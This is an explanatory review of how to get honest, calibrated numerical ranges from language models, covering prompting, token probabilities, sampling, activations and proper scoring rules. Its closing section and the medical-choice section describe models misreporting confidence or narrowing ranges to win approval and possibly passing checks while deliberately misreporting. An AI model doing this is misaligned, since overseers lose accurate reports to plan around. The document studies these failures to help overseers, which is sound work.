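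Asking for weights may make the estimates worse. In a follow-up experiment, it raised the average error on two kinds of probability problem by 2.8 and 2.1 points, compared with asking for five estimates without weights. But when Jhang took the replies that included weights and averaged the five estimates with and without them, the error changed by only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights must have changed the estimates that the models produced.

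Giving a best estimate first looked more promising in a small pilot. GPT-4o-mini's average error on probability problems was 10.9 points with a single estimate, 19.3 with five estimates in any order, and 7.3 with one best estimate followed by five more in ascending order. For Qwen3-8B, the errors were 29.9, 18.3 and 14.8. Each average covers only four problems, so the results justify little more than a larger test.

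These results all concern the average of the estimates. Five estimates are too few for the lowest and highest to serve as a range. Even if they were independent draws from a calibrated belief, that range would contain the truth only two times in three, by the same calculation as for someone who recalls five examples. Estimates that a model writes one after another in the same reply are not independent.

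### Judging each piece of evidence separately

Forecasting systems usually gather evidence and then have a model read all of it and give a forecast. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, split that last judgment into parts. For a numerical forecast, LEAP works as follows:

1. The system sets a starting distribution from the quantity's past values. If there is no reliable history, a model supplies one without seeing the evidence.
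2. The model reads one piece of evidence at a time, in separate calls. For each piece, it reports what value the evidence points to and how strongly.
3. Software groups the pieces that share a source and keeps one from each group. If the starting distribution came from past data, the software also discards any piece whose value is more than four standard deviations from the centre, since this is probably a mistake such as confused units.
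4. A formula combines the starting distribution with the remaining pieces, and the system reads the quantiles off the result.

In the simplest version of the formula, each source of information has a standard deviation σ and contributes 1/σ² to the total precision. The final standard deviation is one divided by the square root of that total. For example, if the starting distribution has a standard deviation of 20 and each of four articles has a standard deviation of 10, the total precision is 1/400 + 4/100 = 0.0425. The final standard deviation is then about 4.9, and the 90% range extends 8 either side of the centre. If all four articles repeat one report, the correct total is 1/400 + 1/100 = 0.0125, and the range should extend almost 15 either side. The grouping in step 3 is important because counting the same report four times would nearly halve the width of the range.

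Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single reading of the same evidence, using five mostly small and cheap models. LEAP improved the score on numerical forecasts for all five, by amounts ranging from less than 1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 96% for GPT-5.4-mini. The score depends on whether a distribution is both close to the truth and suitably narrow, so it can improve without the ranges becoming more honest. The 96% gain probably came from avoiding a few enormous errors.

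The evidence on calibration comes from questions with a fixed set of options. In a smaller diagnostic test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 18.4 percentage points for the single reading and 8.8 for LEAP. Extra computing doesn't explain the difference. When the single reading used the same starting distribution and was averaged over two attempts, it used about as much computing as LEAP but still had a gap of 14.7 points.

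The starting distribution was essential. Without it, LEAP's gap was 21.3 points, worse than the single reading. Without grouping shared sources, the gap was 15.8 points. Anyone who uses this method for ranges should keep both features and check coverage separately, because a formula that gives weak evidence too much weight will produce narrow ranges however carefully the model reads each article.

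### Naming the confidence level

The simplest change with a measured effect on coverage is to state the confidence level. Qin and Andriushchenko asked two models for forecast ranges with and without specifying a 90% confidence level. Coverage rose from 68% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the level was specified.

The comparison is a little unfair to the first version of the question, which didn't ask for 90% confidence. But it shows that these models change their ranges when asked for 90%, whereas Yaniv and Foster's human participants hardly changed theirs.

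Naming the level closed only a third of GPT-5.4's gap to 90% coverage. By the bell-curve calculation, ranges about 16% wider would explain that gain, but reaching 90% would have taken ranges about 64% wider.

GPT-5.4's interval score also improved by more than a third. Widening every range by 16% could not have improved the score nearly that much, so much of the improvement must have come from questions where the original ranges missed by a very wide margin. A few such questions can dominate an average score, so the rise in coverage is the better guide to what an overseer would gain.

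### Reasoning effort

More reasoning helped some models in Qin and Andriushchenko's study. They gave the models background information but no search tool, and varied the reasoning effort. The table shows the coverage of 90% ranges.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |
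| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

Only the improvement for Claude Opus 4.5 is large. The differences for GPT-5.1 are small enough to be due to chance. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit on population statistics, although they tested three of the same models. Across all the reasoning models in their study, ranges widened with more effort, but coverage did not rise significantly. Renda and colleagues also found that reasoning effort made no important difference for o4-mini.

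Unanswered questions explain part of the conflict. Several of the models Hobor and colleagues tested skipped harder questions at low effort, which raised their low-effort results and would have hidden a real improvement at higher effort. Claude Opus 4.5 answered at least 98% of the questions at every effort level, so skipped questions can't explain its result. Extra reasoning did not make it more accurate, since its median error hardly changed.

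The type of question probably matters more. A news forecast comes with background that a model can use to work out a trend or a plausible worst case. Reasoning helps less with a question such as what share of a particular group has a certain health condition, because a model that doesn't know the relevant facts can't deduce them.

Very low coverage also makes improvements harder to detect. By the bell-curve calculation, making every range 10% wider adds almost 5 percentage points to a model's coverage if it starts at 70%, but only 2 points if it starts at 20%. Most of Hobor and colleagues' models had coverage closer to 20% than to 70%, so their ranges could widen noticeably with little effect on coverage.

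### Web search

Search raised coverage in QuantSightBench, mainly for the open-weight models, but in a small trial by Hobor and colleagues it made estimates worse more often than better across the four models whose results they report. The trial used 25 questions from each of the four sources, and models could search the web up to five times per question. With search, the median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. The median error roughly halved for GPT-5.2, the least accurate of the four without search, but that result is based on only 32 questions, too few to rule out chance.

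Both studies fit the idea that search helps most when a model knows little to begin with. The harm to stronger models may come from the type of question. News articles often contain recent figures for the quantity being forecast. Hobor and colleagues' exact statistics are unlikely to have been published, so a search might find a figure for a different year, age group or definition. A model that adopted such a figure could do worse than one that relied on its general knowledge. Search did the most harm on the NHANES health questions, where it improved only a quarter of the estimates.

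The two studies also measured different things. Qin and Andriushchenko report coverage, while Hobor and colleagues report how search changed the error of the central estimate. A search that turns up conflicting figures could make the estimate worse but still improve the range, if the model widened the range because of the conflict.

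## Can a range be read from a model's samples and probabilities instead of its words?

You can derive a range from a model's token probabilities, repeated answers or internal activations without asking it to state one. All three methods describe the answers the model would give, which can cluster far from the truth. Only token probabilities have a measured gain in coverage. In one study that gain came with much wider ranges, and in another it depended mainly on known answers.

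### Token probabilities

If the answer to a question is a single token, the model's next-token probabilities already form a distribution over answers. Epstein and colleagues used them to build ranges for their Fermi questions, where every answer is a power of ten:

1. The model has to reply with nothing but a whole number, the exponent.
2. The researchers record the 20 most probable first tokens and rescale the probabilities of the whole numbers among them to total 100%.
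3. Starting with the most probable number, they add numbers to a set until the total passes the confidence level.
4. For scoring, the range runs from the smallest number in the set to the largest.

With the token method, GPT-4o-mini's coverage rose from 63% to 85% at the 90% level, from 59% to 89% at the 95% level, and from 64% to 90% at the 99% level. Part of the gain may come from the change of prompt, because the model could reason briefly before stating a range but had to answer at once under the token method.

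This method works only if the provider reveals token probabilities. Of the three companies whose models Epstein and colleagues tested, only OpenAI revealed enough of them. The method is also better suited to models that answer immediately. If a model reasons first, the probabilities at its final answer reflect only the uncertainty left after that one line of reasoning.

#### Better coverage, worse score

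At the 90% level, GPT-4o-mini's interval score got worse, from 27.9 to 33.3, even though its coverage improved. The score improved at the 95% level (55.6 to 52.7) and at the 99% level (237.6 to 191.0). The score is the range's width plus a penalty for every power of ten by which the range misses. This penalty is 20 points at the 90% level and 200 at the 99% level, so widening a range is more likely to improve the score at the higher level.

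Suppose that stated ranges span two powers of ten, token ranges span ten, and every miss is by one power of ten. At the 90% level, GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges missed 37% of the time and its token ranges missed 15%. The average score, where lower is better, would be 2 + 20 × 0.37 = 9.4 for the stated ranges and 10 + 20 × 0.15 = 13 for the token ranges. At the 99% level, the same widths would give 74 for the stated ranges and 30 for the token ranges.

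One stray token can make a range much wider. Suppose a model gives 60% to 13, 20% to 12, 8% to 14 and 3% to 3. The first three probabilities total 88%. Adding the 3 takes the total past 90%, but the range then runs from 3 to 14 instead of from 12 to 14.

Epstein and colleagues recommend the method when no questions with known answers are available. But they used their 500 training questions to choose how much to flatten or sharpen the probabilities before scoring the ranges, so the scores benefited from known answers.

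#### Numbers with several digits

Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, extended the method to correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1. They asked GPT-4o to predict 2,096 correlations from descriptions of the data. Because most numbers take more than one token, they took the most probable tokens at each position in the answer, combined them into every valid number, and multiplied the token probabilities to get a probability for each number. The result is approximate because the probabilities at later positions depend on the tokens the model actually wrote before them, even when the combined number uses different ones.

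The result is a set of isolated values, such as 0.65 and 0.70, so they replaced each value with a small bell curve and added the curves together. The width of these curves mattered more than the token probabilities.

| Source of the 95% range | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation stated by GPT-4o | 49.1% |
| Token probabilities, curve width from a standard rule | 59.9% |
| Token probabilities, curve width tuned on 300 known correlations | 89.2% |
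| No model, with all correlations equally likely | 92.3% |

Token probabilities alone added about 11 points, and tuning the width added another 29. The tuned curves had a standard deviation of 0.4, which is five times the typical value under the standard rule and very wide for a scale 2 units long. The model was still useful, because the most probable value was off by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.51 without a model.

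The stated ranges in the same study seem to have been so narrow because GPT-4o reported the usual sampling error and left out the uncertainty due to its lack of information about the data. It gave a standard deviation of exactly 0.1 for 74% of the correlations, which is about what chance variation alone would produce in a sample of 100 when the true correlation is zero. When Gong and Castro Fernandez replaced the column names with random strings, leaving the model no information about the data, it still gave 0.1 in 46 of 50 cases.

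### Repeated answers

Sampling works with any model you can query more than once. You ask the same question in, say, 100 separate conversations, sort the answers, and take the 5% and 95% quantiles as a 90% range. A few repeats aren't enough because, like a few remembered examples, they tend to miss the extreme values and make the range too narrow.

The spread also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At zero, it always picks the most probable token and the answers barely vary. In a study of demand for Pampers, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that at a temperature of 1, repeated answers had nearly the same average as the token probabilities, though they were noisier. Above 1.8, the model produced nonsense. Users can't always choose the temperature. OpenAI fixes it at 1 for gpt-5-mini, according to *Statistically Supported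 LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026). Epstein and colleagues proposed choosing the temperature at which sampled ranges best fit questions with known answers, but dropped the experiment because of its cost.

A model's answers can be very similar when it is asked the same numerical question repeatedly. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and differences between repeats accounted for about 4% of the variance, so the typical spread among repeats was about a fifth of the spread across all the forecasts. Whether that is too narrow depends on how large the model's errors were.

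#### Combining repeated ranges

Another option is to ask for a range many times and combine the replies. For a 90% range, you take the 5% quantile of all the lower ends and the 95% quantile of all the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues proved that this recovers the correct range under their perception-tunnel theory, in which each reply draws on only one slice of the model's belief. The theorem has these assumptions:

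- The full belief is a continuous distribution over an unbroken interval.
- Every slice holds the same share β of the probability, and its position is random, with all positions equally likely and each reply independent of the others.
- The model works out the central range of its slice without error.

As the number of replies grows, the two combined quantiles then approach the 5% and 95% quantiles of the full belief, even if you don't know β.

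Suppose a model's full belief about the length of a job is spread evenly from 0 to 100 hours, and each reply draws on a slice that holds 60% of it. Each slice is 60 hours long and starts somewhere between 0 and 40. The model leaves out 5% of the slice, or 3 hours, at each end, so a slice that starts at 10 gives a range of 13 to 67 hours. Over many replies:

- The lower ends are spread evenly from 3 to 43, and their 5% quantile is 3 + 0.05 × 40 = 5.
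- The upper ends are spread evenly from 57 to 97, and their 95% quantile is 57 + 0.95 × 40 = 95.

The combined range is 5 to 95 hours, which is the correct 90% range for this belief. Each reply's range covers only 54% of the belief. Averaging the ends instead would give 23 to 77 hours, which also covers 54%. With 100 replies, each combined end would typically be within about an hour of its correct value.

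The method's accuracy depends on why the replies vary. If a model gives the same narrow range every time, the combined range will be just as narrow. If the endpoints are right on average but vary randomly between replies, the combined range will be too wide, because the 5% quantile of the lower endpoints will fall below the correct lower endpoint.

Epstein and colleagues did not test the method on a model, and no later test seems to have been published. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) comes closest. It collects repeated estimates and stated ranges from several models, but its research questions are about whether combining answers improves accuracy. Sampling 100 replies to each of FermiEval's 500 questions would take 50,000 replies, which is affordable with a small model.

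#### Why answers that agree can all be wrong

Sampling can only reveal errors that change from one answer to the next. If a model has learned a wrong figure, misreads the units or always makes the same bad assumption, every sample will contain the same error. Many models in Hobor and colleagues' study greatly underestimated health percentages, and asking such a model a hundred times could produce a hundred answers that are far too low. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, distinguishes the spread of estimates from the correlation between their errors, because averaging cancels errors only when they are weakly correlated.

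*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" when 15 random samples all agree with the wrong answer the model gives without randomness. Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that a method for detecting errors from disagreement did slightly worse than chance on such cases.

Althoubi also found that reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often. The experiment tested two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, with and without written reasoning, on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model used reasoning. For the larger model on one mathematics test, the probability rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so there were fewer errors to detect. These questions have a single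 correct answer, and numerical estimates may behave differently. If estimates behave the same way, ranges sampled from reasoning models will be too narrow on the questions those models get wrong.

Changing the wording of the question between samples may expose more of the model's uncertainty. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared a base version of Llama 2, trained only to predict text, with the chat version. Wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's, and repeating one wording would miss that variation. Rewording still can't expose an error that the model makes under every wording.

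### Internal activations

As a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which determine its token probabilities. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained a small predictor to estimate the spread of a model's answers from its activations, without sampling:

1. They gave Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, a series of numbers to continue, and recorded the activations in its last eight layers at the end of the series.
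2. They sampled 100 next values from the model for each series.
3. They trained the predictor to estimate seven quantiles of those samples from the activations. It first estimates the order of magnitude and then the value within it, so that very large numbers don't dominate the training.
4. For a new series, the predictor gives all seven quantiles after the model has read the series once.

On artificial series, the predictor's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's sampled values. On real series, they contained 88.5% when the training data included other series from the same datasets, 82.1% when the datasets were new, and 67.7% when the predictor had trained only on artificial series.

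These percentages measure how well the predictor reproduces the model's own answers, not how often its ranges contain the true value. If a model's samples cluster around a wrong value, an accurate predictor will give a narrow range around that value. Piskorz and colleagues did compare single predictions with the true next value, and the predictor's errors were almost the same size as the model's.

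The predictor is cheaper to use than repeated sampling, since its estimate of the next value was about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples. But only the developer, or someone running an open-weight model, can read the activations it needs. Each model also needs its own predictor, and training one requires many samples from that model, so the method saves money only for someone who will ask many similar questions.

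### Base and instruction-tuned models

Samples may be more informative before developers train a model to follow instructions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each of many trivia and mathematics questions and used the most common answer's share of the 50 as the model's confidence. When base models answered directly, this confidence closely matched how often the answer was right, even for very small models. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident.

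The researchers attribute the base models' calibration to their training. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, making that answer less likely would improve its predictions of text, so training should remove the mismatch. This explanation applies only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. Long reasoning makes that harder, and base models did become poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned first.

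The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained further on people's preferences between answers. This supports the suspicion that training on preferences makes models overconfident, at least for short answers.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared numerical forecasts from base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model received 60 steps of a series as unlabelled numbers and continued it ten times. One hundred of the series were simulated epidemics, in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. Another hundred grew in a straight line.

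The researchers used an error score that compares the whole set of sampled forecasts with the outcome. At 210 steps ahead, instruction tuning made the score at least ten times worse for 41% of the epidemics with the smaller model and 63% with the larger one, but for none of the straight-line series. At 16 steps ahead, it did not worsen the score that much for any epidemic.

Instruction tuning therefore made long-range forecasts much worse when growth later reversed, but little or no worse when growth was steady. The score combines errors of position and width, so it doesn't show whether the sampled ranges were too narrow. Meta's instruction tuning also combines several kinds of training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of approval training. Because the models continued a series instead of stating a range, the result doesn't show how instruction tuning affects stated ranges.

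### Is any of these closer to the model's belief?

The variation in a model's sampled answers is a poor measure of its belief when the question asks for a best estimate. Someone who thinks a job will take between 20 and 60 hours, most likely 40, should answer "40" every time. A model that did the same would show no spread, however unsure it was. If a model's belief is instead defined as how its answers vary, a sampled range matches it by definition.

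Asking for a random plausible value instead of a best estimate would avoid this problem only if the model could draw values with the right frequencies. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that models often fail to do this even when the prompt specifies the distribution, though further training on such tasks helped all twelve models they tested.

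Some evidence suggests that a model's stated uncertainty contains information that its probabilities and samples lack. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that activations formed around the time a model answers carry information that helps determine the confidence it later states, and that token probabilities account for only part of that information. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by asking them to predict each chemical property three times and to state a standard deviation. On data the models had not memorised, the spread of the three predictions identified the larger errors better than the stated standard deviation did in only 8 of 126 comparisons. Three predictions give a very rough measure of spread, so more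 samples might have done better. The study also didn't check whether the stated standard deviations were the right size.

Other results favour the probabilities over the model's words. Small models often state nearly full confidence whether they are right or wrong, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better. GPT-4o habitually states a standard deviation of 0.1 for correlations, so that figure is hard to regard as a belief about any particular one. A stated forecast can also leave out a possibility that the model has just written down. When Merrill and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 price data from Brazil in the late 1980s, it wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize", but its forecast followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

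None of these methods consistently produces a range closer to the model's belief than the range it states. Comparing a model's repeated answers with its stated range can still show that the range is too narrow, but it can't show that the range is wide enough.

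## Can scoring make an honest range the model's best answer?

Scoring can make an honest range the best answer on average, but it requires a suitable formula, such as the interval score, and something that pushes the model towards a good score. Telling a model that it will be scored has had little effect on most of the models tested. Training on scores of this kind has improved calibration, but the available coverage results are for ranges drawn from a model's samples, not for the ranges it states.

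### How simple rewards fail

Rewarding a model for every range that contains the truth encourages it to give the widest range the form accepts. Rewarding coverage of exactly 90% over a set of questions is no better, since the model could meet the target with nine enormous ranges and one that can't be right.

Penalizing width as well as misses helps, but if the penalty for a miss is fixed, the probability that the best range covers still depends on how uncertain the model is. Suppose a model is estimating how many hours a job will take, and it loses one point per hour of width and 97 points for any miss. If its belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 hours, the range with the lowest expected penalty holds 90% of the probability, as intended. With a standard deviation of 2 hours, the best range holds 98.5%. With a standard deviation of 50 hours, the best answer is a single number,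 because widening the range adds more to the expected penalty than it removes by making a miss less likely. A fixed penalty therefore encourages the least honest ranges on the questions where the model is most uncertain.

### The interval score

The interval score avoids this by making the penalty grow with the size of the miss. For a range from l to u with confidence level 1 − α, it is:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the nearest end, if the range misses)

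Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each hour by which the range misses the true value adds as much to the score as 20 hours of width.

To see why an honest range does best, let F(x) be the probability, according to the model's belief, that the true value is at or below x. Raising the lower end by a tiny amount saves that amount of width. It also adds 2/α times that amount to the penalty whenever the truth lies below the range, which has probability F(l). At the best lower end, the saving and the extra cost balance:

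−1 + (2/α) F(l) = 0, so F(l) = α/2.

The same reasoning at the upper end gives:

1 − (2/α) (1 − F(u)) = 0, so F(u) = 1 − α/2.

The ends of a central 90% range are the 5% and 95% quantiles. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the belief. Statisticians call a score *proper* if an honest report gives the best expected result.

Suppose the model's belief about the job is a bell curve centred on 40 hours, with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows the average score for three ranges at the 90% level. Some totals differ slightly from the sum because of rounding.

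| Range | Width | Average penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the honest width (32 to 48 hours) | 16 | 46 | 63 |
| Honest (24 to 56 hours) | 33 | 8 | 41 |
| Twice the honest width (7 to 73 hours) | 66 | under 0.1 | 66 |

Smaller departures from honesty worsen the score much less. A range 20% too narrow has coverage of only 81%, but its average score is 44, just 6% worse than the honest range's. Chance can easily hide a difference that small, because the honest range incurs no penalty nine times in ten and an average penalty of 84 points when it misses. The score is therefore a noisy guide to whether ranges are too narrow, and coverage is still worth checking.

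The score also reflects how much the model knows. For a bell-shaped belief, the honest 90% range scores about 4.1 times the standard deviation, so a model with half the uncertainty gets half the score. The honest range for this job scores 35 at the 80% level and 47 at 95%, so scores at different confidence levels aren't comparable.

#### Quantities of very different size

If a set of questions includes a death toll in the hundreds and a national budget in the billions, the budget will determine the average score. Qin and Andriushchenko avoided this by taking logarithms of both ends of each range and of the true value before scoring. Ranges of 100 to 200 and 1 million to 2 million then have the same width. The honest answer stays the same because logarithms keep values in the same order, so the value with 5% of the probability below it doesn't change.

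Logarithms don't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as a company's profit. For these, the questioner can divide each score by a typical size chosen in advance. Dividing by the true value instead would make the best-scoring range too low, because misses would count for more when the true value was small.

#### Scores for single quantiles and whole distributions

*Quantile loss* scores each end of a range separately, which makes it convenient for the two-point format. For a 5% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 per unit when the truth falls below the stated value and 0.05 per unit when it falls above. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that the quantile loss for a range is the interval score multiplied by α/4, so the two always rank ranges in the same order.

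The *continuous ranked probability score* does the same for a full distribution. At each possible value, it compares the probability the model gave to outcomes up to that value with 1 if the true outcome was at or below it, or 0 if the true outcome was above it, then squares the differences and adds them up. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) includes the score in a training reward for forecasts of how fast a program will run, with the possible speeds divided into seven bins. The score penalizes probability placed one bin from the truth less than probability placed several bins away, so it would also suit SPIES-style answers.

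### Announcing a score is different from training on it

An overseer can use a score to compare models without telling them about it. Epstein and colleagues used the interval score this way, as did Qin and Andriushchenko. Their prompts didn't mention the score, so their results don't show how a model would respond to the incentive.

Explaining in the prompt how a range will be scored could at most get a model to report its belief faithfully. If the model's belief about the job is too narrow, the range with the best expected score under that belief will also be too narrow. Training scores ranges against actual outcomes, so it can correct the belief as well as the report.

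A model's belief may also change from one attempt to the next. Epstein and colleagues point out that such a model could defend each narrow range as an honest account of what it believed at the time. They want a stricter standard of honesty, in which the range reflects the average of the beliefs the model would form over many attempts.

#### Does announcing a score change the answers?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no medical questions to test the effect of telling models how their answers would be scored. They described patients to GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and asked for the probability of a condition such as heart disease or diabetes. One version of the prompt added that the answer would be scored by its squared difference from the true outcome, which is a proper score.

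| Model | Typical variation when repeating the ordinary prompt | Typical change when announcing the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 11.0 points | 10.8 points |
| GPT-5, high effort | 8.9 points | 7.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1 points | 9.5 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 points | 21.8 points |

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the announcement changed the answers no more than repeating the question did. Llama's answers changed a lot, but the comparison measures only the size of the change, so it doesn't show whether they became more accurate.

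The announcement may have had no effect because the models were already reporting their beliefs as well as they could, or because a bad score had no consequences for them. Paying people gives them a stake in the result, but Yamin and colleagues note that it is hard to give a model a credible one.

The experiment covered probabilities, but an overseer could easily try the equivalent for ranges by adding a sentence such as "each hour by which the range misses is penalized as much as 20 hours of width". This might help for a different reason, by explaining what a 90% range means.

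### Do models act on the beliefs they state?

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated probabilities match their choices. In a separate conversation, they described the same patient to each model and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information relevant to the choice, then considering the choice alongside that probability shouldn't improve predictions of whether the patient is ill.

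The choice contained extra information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Adding it to the stated probability reduced the average prediction error by 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. For DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at minimal effort, the reduction was small enough that it could be due to chance. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the extra information.

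Noise could explain this even if the models weren't withholding anything. Their stated probabilities varied by about 10 points between repetitions, so each one was a noisy measure of the model's assessment of the patient. A choice made in a new conversation provides a second noisy measure, and two are usually more informative than one.

The choices mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. This was clear in nine of the 16 combinations and uncertain in six. Only Llama's choices about fever clearly broke the pattern. The stated probabilities were therefore a fair guide to what the stronger models would do. However, Yamin and colleagues caution that a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport and still pass both tests.

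In a similar test for ranges, the overseer would ask a model how many hours to reserve for a job when each hour of overrun costs 19 times as much as each unused hour. The reservation with the lowest expected cost is the model's 95% quantile, which should match the upper end of its 90% range. If the model states a range of 30 to 50 hours but reserves 65, its decision reflects more uncertainty than its range does. The overseer should then plan around 65 hours.

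### Training on a score

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces several answers to each question, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using the interval score as the reward but didn't try it. No one seems to have published coverage results for a model trained with that reward.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, come closest to making an honest range the model's best answer. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, to predict properties of programs and molecules, and used the spread of its repeated answers as the measure of its uncertainty. Rewarding each answer for being close to the truth would remove that spread, because the model would score best by giving the same central estimate every time. They therefore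 rewarded each answer for how much it improved the continuous ranked probability score of the whole set.

In their example, the model answers 3, 4 and 8, and the truth is 5. The 8 has the largest squared error, but it is the only answer above the truth. The three answers together score 0.89, where lower is better. Removing the 8 raises the score to 1.25, and removing the 3 raises it to 1.00, so the 8 gets more credit than the 3.

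The table shows the gap between 90% and the actual coverage of the model's 90% ranges, averaged over five sets of data.

| Training method | Average gap from 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| Imitating correct answers | 15 points |
| Rewarding low squared error | 42 points |
| Rewarding a good set of answers | 3 points |

Training on the set also made the model's average predictions more accurate. But the 3-point gap in coverage is the result of both training and correction, because Park and colleagues adjusted the spread for all three methods after training and before measuring coverage. The test questions were also of the same kinds as the training questions.

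The poor result for squared error may help explain why models' ranges are too narrow. Much of the training on checkable problems rewards each answer separately for being right. If that has the same effect as squared error did here, a model's repeated answers will cluster more tightly than its knowledge justifies.

#### Does the choice of score matter?

Different proper scores reward the same honest answer in theory, but training on them can produce different models. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 7,000 yes-or-no questions about news events, using a different proper score each time. On new questions, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 11.0 percentage points before training. It fell to 4.3 points with a logarithmic score and 5.7 with a squared-error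 score, but only to 9.5 with a score that concentrates its penalties on probabilities near 50%.

The main comparison used one training run per score, so small differences could be luck. But the weak result for the last score makes sense, because that score barely penalises a model for saying 5% instead of 15%, and most of the events in the questions didn't happen. The ordinary and logarithmic interval scores could differ in the same way, since both are lowest for the honest range but they penalise different mistakes most heavily.

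Some rewards in use are not proper, according to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). One example is a penalty equal to the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the model is right, 0 if it is wrong). A model that is 70% sure minimizes its expected penalty by stating 100%, which gives 0.30, compared with 0.42 for stating 70%.

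*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) discusses another problem, which arises when a model is trained to give both an answer and its confidence. A model scored only on its confidence could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. The paper adds a reward for correctness, which makes the most probable answer the best one to give when the confidence score is squared error. The interval score doesn't need this addition, because a model can't get a good score without a narrow range near the truth.

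#### Does the training carry over to new questions?

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state how likely its trivia answers were to be wrong. They compared a squared-error reward with a reward for matching a precomputed target. To compute the target, they measured how much the model's sampled answers varied in meaning, then used questions with known answers to convert that variation into a probability of error. The table shows the average gap between stated and actual error rates.

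| Version of the model | Trivia questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with written reasoning | 34% | 22% |
| Trained on squared error | 16% | 33% |
| Trained to match the target | 7% | 3% |

Training on squared error helped with trivia but left the model worse calibrated on mathematics than the untrained model was when it reasoned first. The other method did well on both. One likely reason is that a target calculated from many samples gives the model more precise feedback than a single right-or-wrong result. The comparison used one small model, so it is stronger evidence that training on a proper score can fail to carry over than that the other method usually carries over.

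*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* does not use known answers. Its method samples a model's answers, adds phrases such as "possibly" or "very likely" according to how well they agree, and trains the model on the result. For one model, a faithfulness score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. A similar method could teach a model to state ranges as wide as the spread of its own samples, which would make the ranges faithful but not necessarily calibrated.

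### When a score stops rewarding honesty

A proper score rewards honesty only if the range doesn't affect anything else the model gains. Suppose an overseer approves a job only if the upper end of the model's range is 50 hours or less. In the earlier example, the honest upper end is 56 hours. Lowering it to 50 worsens the expected score from about 41 to 47 and raises the chance that the job exceeds the upper end from 5% to 16%. If approval is worth more than 6 points to the model, its best answer is to lower the upper end to 50.

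*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for models that state a probability of success before they act. If a model gains from approval, and approval depends on the stated probability, a proper score no longer makes honesty the best policy. The model does best by overstating its confidence whenever the approval it gains is worth more than the score it loses. In experiments, three families of open-weight models overstated their confidence as predicted.

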